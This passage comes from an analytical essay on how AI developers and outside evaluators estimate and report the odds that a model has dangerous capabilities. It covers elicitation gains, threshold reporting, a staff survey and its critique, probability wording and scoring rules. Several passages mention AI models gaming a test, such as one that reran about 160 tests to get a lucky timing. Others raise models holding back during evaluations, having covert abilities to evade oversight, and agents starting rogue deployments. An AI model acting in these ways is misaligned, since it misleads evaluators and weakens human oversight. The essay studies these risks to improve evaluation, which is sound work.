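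Outsiders have since won an Olympiad medal with the same model by generating many answers and having a language model judge them, a method that Wallace and colleagues had listed among those they hadn't tried. The medal shows that Wallace and colleagues had not reached the model's limits in programming, though contest programming is quite different from breaking into networks.

A second result comes closer to hacking. After Anthropic announced that Mythos had found old flaws in widely used software, the security company AISLE gave the relevant pieces of code to smaller models. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and that a small open model worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* identifies that model as gpt-oss-120b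 and says it needed only one run. AISLE sells an AI product for finding flaws, and it gave the models a lot of help. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review of the dispute by a former penetration tester, the prompt for the OpenBSD flaw told the models which part of the code's arithmetic to consider, and AISLE did not ask them to build a working attack.

That fits OpenAI's findings better than it first appears, because Wallace and colleagues saw the model fail mainly at organising long tasks, and AISLE's set-up had removed that part of the job. When another company, Semgrep, pointed Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models at the right files and asked them only to find vulnerabilities, none found either flaw. However, The Decoder reports that in a test by the firm Vidoc, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Two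 competent teams therefore got opposite results for Opus 4.6 on the same flaw within a few months. Such retests are easier than the original search because anyone designing them already knows that a flaw exists and roughly where it is.

### Missing results

Teams that get a large gain out of a model are more likely to publish than teams that get nothing, so published results can greatly overstate the average gain. Suppose that gains across all projects average 5 points and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and that teams publish only gains above 15. About one project in six would be published, and the average published gain would be about 20 points, four times the true average.

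The most frequently cited survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), reviews published techniques of five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. It compares them by converting each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the original training computation to get the same result. AISI's figure of five to twenty times is in the same unit. The survey is a good guide to what successful techniques achieve, but it provides little evidence about how often an attempt to find one succeeds.

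Kojima and colleagues reported results for all twelve of their question sets. Scores rose by 61 and 30 points on the two sets in their abstract, but the median gain across all twelve was about 20 points, and scores fell on two sets.

Other pressures work in the opposite direction, toward smaller reported gaps. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to find a small gap, and two of the clearest small gaps on record come from OpenAI's own study and from METR, which lacked full access. People who find a way to draw out a dangerous ability may keep quiet about it, and Wallace and colleagues deliberately left out the details of their training. Published first scores may also understate what the models could do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) of 4,766 evaluation papers, which found that the typical paper described conditions well behind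 the best available at the time.

The best remedy is to record attempts before anyone knows how they will turn out. AISI's protocol partly does this. Its researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis for each elicitation experiment, run a pilot, and report both failures and successes to their colleagues in a common format. But those reports are internal, so outside evaluators can't yet use them to estimate how often strong elicitation effort adds nothing.

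### A rough prior

To get a prior from past results, an evaluator has to ask a specific question. If a model solves 30% of a set of tasks and the pass mark is 50%, for example, the prior is the share of past comparisons in which better elicitation of the same weights added at least 20 percentage points. The table counts these comparisons. For Project Naptime, it uses twenty attempts for both the weaker and the stronger result, and the corrected memory tests. The delay is the time from the model's release to the stronger result, except for Naptime, where it starts from Meta's scores.

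| Project | Model | Delay | Comparisons | Median gain, in points | Gains of 20 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | Under a year | 12 | 20 | 6 |
| Glazunov and Brand | Two GPT and two Gemini models | 2 months | 8 | 26 | 6 |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4 months | 1 | 62 | 1 |
| METR | GPT-4 | 9 months | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, hacking | Before release | 1 | Within error | 0 |
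| Samadi and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, programming | 2 months | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Six models, averaged | 3 to 13 months | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Thirteen of the 29 comparisons, or 45%, show a gain that large. Comparisons from the same project tend to give similar results, so averaging the shares from the seven projects is safer, and gives 32%. If for every project in the table there were another, unpublished project that found no large gain, the figure would be 16%.

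Most of the variation in gains comes from the quality of the first test. Kojima's, Naptime's and Turtayev's first tests left out something basic, such as written reasoning, suitable tools or a second attempt, and 13 of their 21 comparisons gained 20 points or more. In the other four projects the first test was already competent, and none of the eight comparisons gained that much, though Samadi and colleagues fell only one point short. A common correction for such a small sample adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives an estimated 10% chance of gaining 20 points or more after a competent first test, or 17% if only the four projects count as independent.

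An evaluator could therefore start with a probability of 30% to 60% for a model that has had only a basic test, with the lower figure allowing for unpublished failures, and 10% to 20% for one that has had a good scaffold, generous budgets and some fine-tuning. AISI's hacking results are a reason to be stricter about what counts as generous, because a competent scaffold still missed a great deal at 2.5 million tokens. These results aren't in the table because AISI reports them in hours rather than points. A hacking test with a similar token limit should count as a basic test.

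These starting points are less reliable for newer models. Developers now train models to reason in steps and use tools without being asked, so the simple techniques of 2022 and 2024 should add less, but larger budgets seem to add more with each generation. Gains on one model also don't carry over exactly to another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites work by Ndzomga (2026) on 33 scaffolds, which found that changing the scaffold made predictions of a model's score less accurate, although the ranking of the models stayed stable.

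The record is also short. No delay in the table is much longer than a year, because few people spend serious money on a model once a better one is available. The record can inform a claim restricted to methods that are already public, but it is almost no help with a claim that runs to 2029 about weights anyone can download. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, an early attempt to project such improvements, warns that much of its analysis is guesswork.

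## How do developers and evaluators express these judgements?

Evaluators rarely publish a percentage, even if they have estimated one, such as by starting at 15% and lowering it to 6% after another round of good tests fails to find the ability. Developers report their tests in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. They usually write that the model is below a threshold, that they cannot rule the ability out, or that the risk is "low" or "very low". Anthropic did attach percentages to some of its judgements about Claude 3 Opus in 2024.

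### Below the threshold, or not ruled out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 compares many of the model's scores with fixed thresholds, some of which Anthropic calls rule-out thresholds. The idea is that a model that fails an easier task cannot do the dangerous one, so a score below the threshold is evidence of safety. A score above it is much weaker evidence of danger, because a model may pass the easier task and still lack the dangerous ability.

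Reporting only that a score was "below" or "above" a threshold leaves out how close it was. On 45 hard software problems, the threshold was solving more than 22.5 on average, and Opus 4.6 solved 21.24. On a set of small research projects, the threshold was 0.6 and the model scored 0.61. The first result counts as below and the second as above, but both are too close to the threshold to change a careful reader's credence much.

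Developers can also change a threshold after setting it. In one trial, biology experts used Opus 4.6 to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had planned to treat an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which makes a warning less likely. The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 errors. Users of the previous model, however, had averaged 5.6, which is not far from the old threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects developers to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if the threshold's wording doesn't cover it.

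By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so those tests could no longer support a claim that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, explains that under its new policy the company puts less emphasis on "rule-in" and "rule-out" and more on its overall judgement of risk.

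"Cannot rule out" tells a reader almost nothing about how likely an ability is. OpenAI used the phrase about Astra's cyber abilities, and Anthropic was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for stronger biological safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. Taken literally, the phrase applies to every model, because no test can prove that an ability is absent. In practice, it means the writer thinks the ability is more likely than some level they are willing to accept, but writers rarely state that level. A developer that tolerates a 1% chance of being wrong and one that tolerates 20% would start using the phrase about very different models. The phrase does work well as a trigger for precautions, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go without them.

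Outside evaluators express their judgements in similar ways. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. This is more informative than a single pass or fail because it gives different verdicts on an easier task and a harder one. But one reader may take "plausibly" to mean 15% and another 70%.

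### What readers make of probability words

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had helped to produce it, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

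Kent proposed giving a few phrases fixed numerical meanings. For example, "almost certainly not" would mean about 7%, give or take 5 percentage points. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this made judgements seem more exact than they were. American intelligence agencies eventually adopted a scale matching phrases to probabilities, which now appears in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), their standard for analytic writing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also has one.

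| Phrase | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Lowest phrase on the scale | 1–5% ("almost no chance") | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", but a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale would call it "unlikely". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely".

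Readers do not always follow a published scale when they interpret probability words. The psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the wording meant. The volunteers gave figures much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult its scale. Their answers were closer to the intended values when the sentences put the numbers next to the words. Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern.

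This problem is worse when a system card says a model "very likely lacks" an ability, because no official scale applies to system cards. If the developer means there is a 3% chance that the model has the ability, many readers will probably take the phrase to mean 20% or more. Putting the number in the sentence would help more than adding a glossary at the back of the card.

Borrowing an existing scale would not be enough either. In the earlier example, safeguards were worth having whenever the credence exceeded 2%. ICD 203's "very unlikely" lies entirely above that figure, and its "almost no chance" includes values on both sides of it. These scales suit questions such as whether a government will fall, where the difference between 1% and 4% rarely changes a decision. For an ability that could help to kill a great many people, most of the important distinctions are below 5%, where ICD 203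 has only one phrase.

### One word for risk and capability

Anthropic's ratings add another complication because they describe risk, and a model's ability is only one part of risk. One rating covers the risk that the company's own models cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes, which it calls misalignment or sabotage. The wording of this rating has changed several times in less than a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) kept almost the same words and added a rating for automated research, the danger that models take over research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. The table follows both ratings through the documents of 2026.

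| Date | Misalignment | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| February | Very low but not negligible | Very low |
| April, for Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| June, for Mythos 5 | Low | Well below the company's human engineers |
| August | Low | Low, with less confidence than before |

The Axios article *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported the August change in the first column as a rise from "very low" to "low" and gave recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, had already said that the risk "remains" low. It is therefore unclear when the company changed its assessment, or whether it was using the word loosely in June. Numerical estimates would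 have avoided this minor ambiguity.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, sets out the structure behind the August rating. Anthropic divides the risk from its main pathways to catastrophe by type of misalignment. For each type, the risk is the product of how likely the misalignment is to occur, how much harm it would do, and what share of that harm the company's safeguards would fail to prevent. For misalignment that Anthropic has already seen in its models, the likelihood is high and the other two factors are low.

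The claim in this structure closest to a statement about capability is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get round the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Many of the other claims depend on it, because they rely on the absence of detected sabotage as evidence that there was none. But the final rating can change even if the credence in that claim does not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has both the covert ability and a reason to use it, a 5% chance that it would then attempt something catastrophic, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.1%. If the company then finds that its safeguards would fail 40% of the time, the risk doubles to 0.2% without any change in the model's capabilities.

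The August report describes an actual gap of this kind in another area. The gap lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It would have raised the risk from any model with dangerous biological knowledge without adding to that knowledge.

Mowshowitz, discussing the August report, points to another reason for the change. Anthropic's individual claims added up to "very low", but the company chose "low" out of caution because it had become more uncertain. This is defensible, and Mowshowitz agrees with it. If a developer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the average is about 5%, so uncertainty can legitimately raise an estimate. However, a reader who sees only the word "low" cannot tell whether the models became more capable, the safeguards turned out worse, or the company knew less.

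Ratings given in words are also hard to combine. If two factors are both "low", their product is 1% if "low" means 10%, but 9% if it means 30%.

### Sixteen members of staff

The best-documented attempt to put a figure on one of these judgements concerned Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The company's policy at the time set a capability threshold: a model would reach it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who worked remotely. Automated tests could no longer show that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, so Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

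In the survey, Anthropic asked whether modest improvements in scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months. The question was fairly well specified as a claim about a fixed model, since it named the job and gave at least a rough elicitation budget. Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles because earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose jobs may be unusually easy to automate. It recognised that lighter users may also know less about what a model can do.

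Eleven of the 16 people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three thought the replacement likely with the improvements, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of these five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the result as 0 of 16.

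The system card called the case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any previous model. It also reported that Opus 4.6, using an experimental scaffold, made a piece of code run 427 times faster, more than double its result with the standard scaffold. The company decided to publish a sabotage risk report for the model, in line with what its policy would have required above the threshold. The February risk report was less cautious. It said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

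METR published its review of that part of the risk report in May. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) takes account of corrections that Anthropic was expected to make, and METR (2026) also released the original version. Its most telling criticism is that someone who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same lowest answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 staff had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

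Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied that the model was dangerous. If two of the eleven who chose "unlikely" had misunderstood the question and imagined a harder job, nobody would have found out. METR treated this as a minor issue. It saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it thought staff might find it harder to defend a worrying answer in person than on a form.

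The survey's wording may have nudged people in the same direction. Staff read in the title and opening that the survey would help decide whether to rule the threshold in or out. The main question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and a description of how long each participant had used the model.

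METR also doubted that staff could answer such a question accurately. Its trial of how AI affected developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of that effect, and it was especially sceptical of their guesses about how much more a model they had barely used could do with better elicitation. Anthropic's figures give some support to this doubt, since the same staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by anything from 30% to 700%. This more than twentyfold spread suggests that they were not all measuring the same thing, though people in different jobs may well gain different amounts.

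One of the 16 did not directly answer the question. In its original review, METR considered this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people ended up below 50%, four of them only after Anthropic contacted them, and that one did not directly answer.

METR also objected to the argument built on the survey. Even if models could not fully automate AI research, they could still accelerate progress dangerously by doing all the engineering, running all the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the direction. The report also gave no argument for treating AI research as an early warning for research in other fields, although METR thought this assumption was probably right.

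METR suggested that future surveys let people enter any percentage, or add an answer closer to "very low", such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". Neither organisation comes much closer than this to defining "very low". The suggested answer also uses "very unlikely" differently from ICD 203, where it means 5–20%, and the IPCC's scale, where it means 0–10%.

A finer set of answers would also be hard to interpret. Suppose that 15 people had answered 0.5% and one had answered 60%. The average would be about 4%, nearly all of it from one person. Readers would at least be able to see the disagreement, but Anthropic would have to decide whether that person was confused or had seen something the others had missed.

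METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the risk report's evidence alone. By the time of the review, METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other evidence, which helped but was not conclusive.

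METR in effect treated months of public use as a very large number of failed attempts. The chance that this use would have revealed the capability is uncertain, since most users were not trying to automate a laboratory and a company that succeeded might not disclose it. It must still be far higher than the chance that a survey of 16 people would have done so. But the public evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so the company based its decision on a weaker case than the one METR eventually accepted.

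### From eighteen staff to no survey

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had the last time, but published them without holding one.

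If the first person's credence was close to 100%, the five together contribute 300 percentage points. The rough average across all 18 people is then 17% if everyone else said zero, and about 53% if everyone else was just under 50%. That range is wide, and an average is only a crude summary of people with different evidence, but even 17% is a long way from "very low".

The raw results for the two models are similar, even though Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a striking leap beyond Opus 4.6. Five of 16 people (31%) initially gave a worrying answer about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 (28%) did so about Mythos Preview. The samples are too small for the difference to mean anything, and the people surveyed and the exact answers on offer may have differed. But if a survey's results hardly change after a leap of that size, the survey is probably a poor way to detect when a model crosses a threshold.

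By then the threshold had changed as well. Under the new policy, a model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Five colleagues who thought that Mythos Preview might do an entry-level job could therefore be right even if the model was not close to the new threshold. Anthropic said it based its verdict mainly on a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, who drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work. The company admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, and published examples of the model's failures to illustrate it. In one, the model finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more tests, many of them on identical code, to try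 to get a lucky measurement.

The AI research part of the June card for Mythos 5 covers shortcomings relative to human researchers, examples of internal use, measures of how much the model speeds up work, and outside testing, but has no heading for a staff survey. On biology, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In August, the company was again less confident about automated research than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to a news report carried by the investment platform Webull.

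The August report includes some percentages. Mowshowitz cites a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, on which Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. These are test scores, not estimated probabilities that a model could replace a researcher, though a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

From February to August, Anthropic continued to judge that its models were below the threshold for automated research, but its stated confidence kept falling. Suppose the company first put the chance that it was wrong at 2%. If that figure doubled with each of three later documents, it would have reached 16% by August. If it rose by a tenth each time, it would have reached 2.7%. The wording is consistent with either increase, but in the earlier example only the rise to 16% would call for a very different level of precaution.

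### Building a probability from an argument

A survey asks people for an overall impression, but evaluators can instead break the judgement into parts, estimate each one and combine the estimates. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using a safety case about cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Theirs was an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to do the harm. Its main claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim depends on two others, that the system would not give attackers useful help with conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Each of these depends on further claims, down to individual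 pieces of evidence.

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for checking whether the argument is logically sound and searching systematically for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt it. To get probabilities for the lowest-level claims, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise, by using language models in place of the experts. This makes the procedure transparent and easy to repeat, but a panel of models can give the same wrong estimate each time.

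Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine the estimates. The product method multiplies the probabilities of all the claims. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the doubt about each claim (100% minus its probability) and subtracts the total from 100%. Barrett and colleagues applied both to a fragment of the argument with seven parts. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part. The product method then gives 0.993⁷, or 95.2%, and the sum of doubts gives 100% − (7 × 0.7%), or 95.1%. With a more realistic 95% for each part, the results fall to 70% and 65%.

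The table applies the same arithmetic, with invented figures for the doubts, to the three-month claim from the earlier network example. The developer wants to argue that five specialists with $200,000 could not get the model to pass.

| Part of the argument | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The testers tried the elicitation methods that matter | 8% |
| The testers were at least as skilled as the five specialists | 6% |
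| The token budget was large enough | 5% |
| The failures were not just bad luck | 3% |
| The model did not hold back in the tests | 2% |
| The grading was sound | 1% |
| The tested version was as capable as the released one | 1% |
| All seven together, by the sum of doubts | 26% |

The developer can claim at least 74% confidence in the argument, or 77% by multiplying. The table also shows where to focus effort. Halving the doubt about elicitation methods would add four percentage points, while perfecting the grading could add only one. Barrett and colleagues recommend choosing which defeaters to tackle in roughly this way, while also considering how much work each would take.

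Multiplying assumes that the parts fail independently, which they probably don't in this example. A weak team may overlook good methods and also set too small a token budget. When an argument needs all its parts, this overlap makes the product too low. In the extreme case, seven parts with a 5% doubt each would all fail in the same circumstances, and confidence in the whole would be 95% instead of 70%. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100% doesn't require independence. If the individual doubts are right, the true confidence can't be lower than the result.

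The error runs in the other direction when any one of several separate arguments would be enough to support a claim, because assuming that they are independent then makes confidence too high. Barrett and colleagues suggest that such arguments could make high confidence easier to reach. Suppose that two of them each have a 10% chance of failing. If they are independent, both fail only 1% of the time. But if both rely on the same elicitation, and there is a 5% chance that it was too weak for either argument to hold, the chance that both fail is about 5.3%. Shared weaknesses limit the value of repeated failed tests in the same way.

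Confidence in an argument is a lower limit on the probability of its conclusion, so 26% doubt about the argument means at most a 26% chance that the model has the ability. If the testers' token budget was too small, for example, their argument fails, but the model may still be unable to break into the networks. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR rejected much of the argument but accepted the conclusion for other reasons.

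The seven parts were a small fragment of a full safety case. With twenty parts, 95% confidence overall would require about 99.7% in each, and nobody has a track record that could justify such a figure for a statement like "the testers were at least as skilled as the attackers". Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers, but they think the exercise is worth doing because it exposes weak points and leads to better safety cases. They also mention that a developer could put a probability inside the claim, arguing that the chance of harm above a certain amount is no more than some percentage. This is easier to support than a claim that there is no risk.

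### Numbers or words

Anthropic's February risk report says that the probabilities in its account of automated research are difficult to assess and that the company has no consensus on a specific likelihood. The usual objection to giving numbers in such cases is that they imply more knowledge than anyone has. That objection applies to a precise figure such as 3.7%, which would be a poor summary of 16 conflicting opinions. But a range of 1–10% conveys the uncertainty better than "very low" does.

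Evidence also suggests that careful forecasters know more than broad phrases can express. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Jeffrey Friedman, Joshua Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to coarser categories, including ones like those in the official scales. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate. Events soon settled the questions in the tournament, so the forecasters could learn from their mistakes. People who judge AI abilities get far less of that feedback, so their precise figures may contain less information. Hardly anyone gets useful feedback on very small probabilities, because it takes hundreds of claims assigned a 1% probability to check whether about 1% of them come true.

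Lawyers may worry that if a developer writes "4% chance that this model can help make a weapon" and a disaster follows, the sentence would be quoted in court as proof that the developer knew of the danger. "Low" is easier to defend, so developers have an incentive to avoid numbers, though none has published how much this affects its wording. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act somewhat weakens that incentive. It forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A vague word can mislead as badly as a wrong number, and an honest estimate with its reasons attached should be fairly safe under the Act.

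The strongest argument for stating probabilities as numbers is that people can check them. No event could show that "very low" was the wrong description of a risk, and if the same company later writes "low", nobody can tell whether it was correcting a mistake. A developer that had given a probability for each of forty claims could compare its record with those of the two invented testers at the beginning. It couldn't make that comparison if it had called all forty "unlikely", even if fifteen turned out to be true.

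Words are still useful alongside numbers because many people find them easier to remember. Most risk reports would also improve if they followed ICD 203's rule against putting a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. Anthropic's February rating for novel biological weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", combines the two, so readers have to guess whether "low" already accounts for the uncertainty.

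For the network example, a developer could write, "We think it very unlikely (10–20%) that five security specialists with $200,000 and three months could get this model to pass on five of the ten test networks, using methods public on 1 December 2026." It could say separately that a month of fine-tuning might move the estimate to 5% or 60%. Anyone with $200,000 and access to the model could test the first claim.

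## How can a claim be scored if "the model lacks it" is never confirmed?

If five specialists spend the $200,000 and get the model to pass on six of the ten networks, the claim is true, and anyone can compare that result with the 10–20% the developer stated. If they fail, five other specialists might still have succeeded, so the claim counts as false only under a rule written down beforehand. Scoring a record of such claims requires a formula that compares probabilities with results, and some way to handle claims that are never settled.

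### Scores that reward an honest number

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the best-known scoring formula because weather forecasters were "playing the system" by choosing forecasts that would score well instead of the ones they believed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) applied the formula to forecasts of rain. A claim given probability p gets a Brier score of (1 − p)² if it proves true and p² if it proves false. Its logarithmic score is −ln p if it proves true and −ln(1 − p) if it proves false. Lower is better for both.

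Suppose that a tester's credence in a claim is 30%. If the tester states s, the expected Brier score is

0.3(1 − s)² + 0.7s² = (s − 0.3)² + 0.21

which is lowest when s is 30%. The expected logarithmic score, −0.3 ln s − 0.7 ln(1 − s), is lowest at the same point. The table compares them with a formula that looks just as reasonable, the plain gap between the stated probability and the result.

| Probability stated | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected plain gap |
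|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.294 | 1.389 | 0.304 |
| 10% | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.340 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.420 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.500 |

A tester who wanted to minimize the plain gap would say 0%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by stating their true credence. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

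The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most at low probabilities. Suppose one tester says 0.5% when the right figure is 3%, and another says 50% when the right figure is 52.5%. The expected Brier score penalises these mistakes equally, while the logarithmic score penalises the first about 23 times as heavily. Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference by treating a proper score as, in effect, an average over many decisions, each with its own break-even probability. The Brier score gives all break-even points equal weight, and the logarithmic score gives far more to those near 0% and 100%. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice for safeguards that are worth having once the probability of the capability exceeds 2%, although its penalty is infinite for anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong.

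### Calibration and discrimination

A single average doesn't show why a tester scored badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Calculating them starts with grouping the claims by stated probability. If the tester gave each claim in a group probability p, and a share q of them proved true, their average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Miscalibration is the average of (p − q)² over all the claims. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's q and the overall share that proved true, so it measures how well the tester separated likely claims from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself, and depends only on the claims. These names follow *Calibration in Context* (2026). Many other works,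 including *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), call discrimination "resolution", which is unrelated to the resolution of a claim.

Here are the parts for the two invented testers from the beginning, and for the colleague who gave all of Tester A's claims 33%.

| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester A | 0 | 0.0819 | 0.2194 | 0.1375 |
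| A's colleague | 0.0000 | 0 | 0.2194 | 0.2194 |
| Tester B | 0.0563 | 0.0513 | 0.2475 | 0.2525 |

Even a perfectly calibrated tester who made forty claims with these probabilities would show a miscalibration of about 0.012 on average by chance, roughly a fifth of B's figure.

B would have scored slightly better by always saying 55%, the share of B's claims that proved true. By the standard in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), B's forecasts would not count as useful, because their miscalibration outweighs their discrimination. But B's judgement is still worth having because, as the forecast specialists Zhu and Ebert point out, a statistical correction can repair miscalibration, though it cannot add discrimination. A reader who knew B's record could read B's 10% as 35%, 30% as 60% and 80% as 90%, which would lower the score on these claims to 0.1963.

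A's and B's scores are not directly comparable, because B's claims were harder to judge. A tester who chooses which claims to make can exploit this. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. A developer with an average of 0.09 would improve its record by declining to judge any claim with a probability between 10% and 90%, and by adding many claims that its chatbot cannot do something absurd.

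### When only a "yes" can arrive

These calculations assume that every claim gets a result, but nobody ever confirms that an ability is absent. Suppose a calibrated evaluator gives each of ten abilities a 30% probability of being present, so about three are present, and later testing finds 60% of those. The evaluator should then expect 1.8 confirmations. Nobody can tell the 1.2 abilities that the tests missed from the seven or so that are absent, so anyone who counts confirmations will think the right probability was 18% rather than 30%.

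If scorers count every unconfirmed claim as false, the Brier score rewards predicting whether a claim will be confirmed rather than whether it is true. The evaluator who honestly says 30% gets 0.162 on average, which is worse than the 0.148 for one who says 18%. The weaker the later testing, the lower the number that scores best, and if nobody retests the models, the best answer is always 0%. A developer could then build a perfect record by giving every capability a 0% chance and keeping outside testers away. Leaving out the unconfirmed claims is no better, because only true claims remain and the best answer is always 100%.

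If the detection rate is known, the correction is to divide by it, and 18% divided by 60% gives back the 30%. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys many problems that have this structure. Medical records, for instance, list diagnosed diseases, but a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it.

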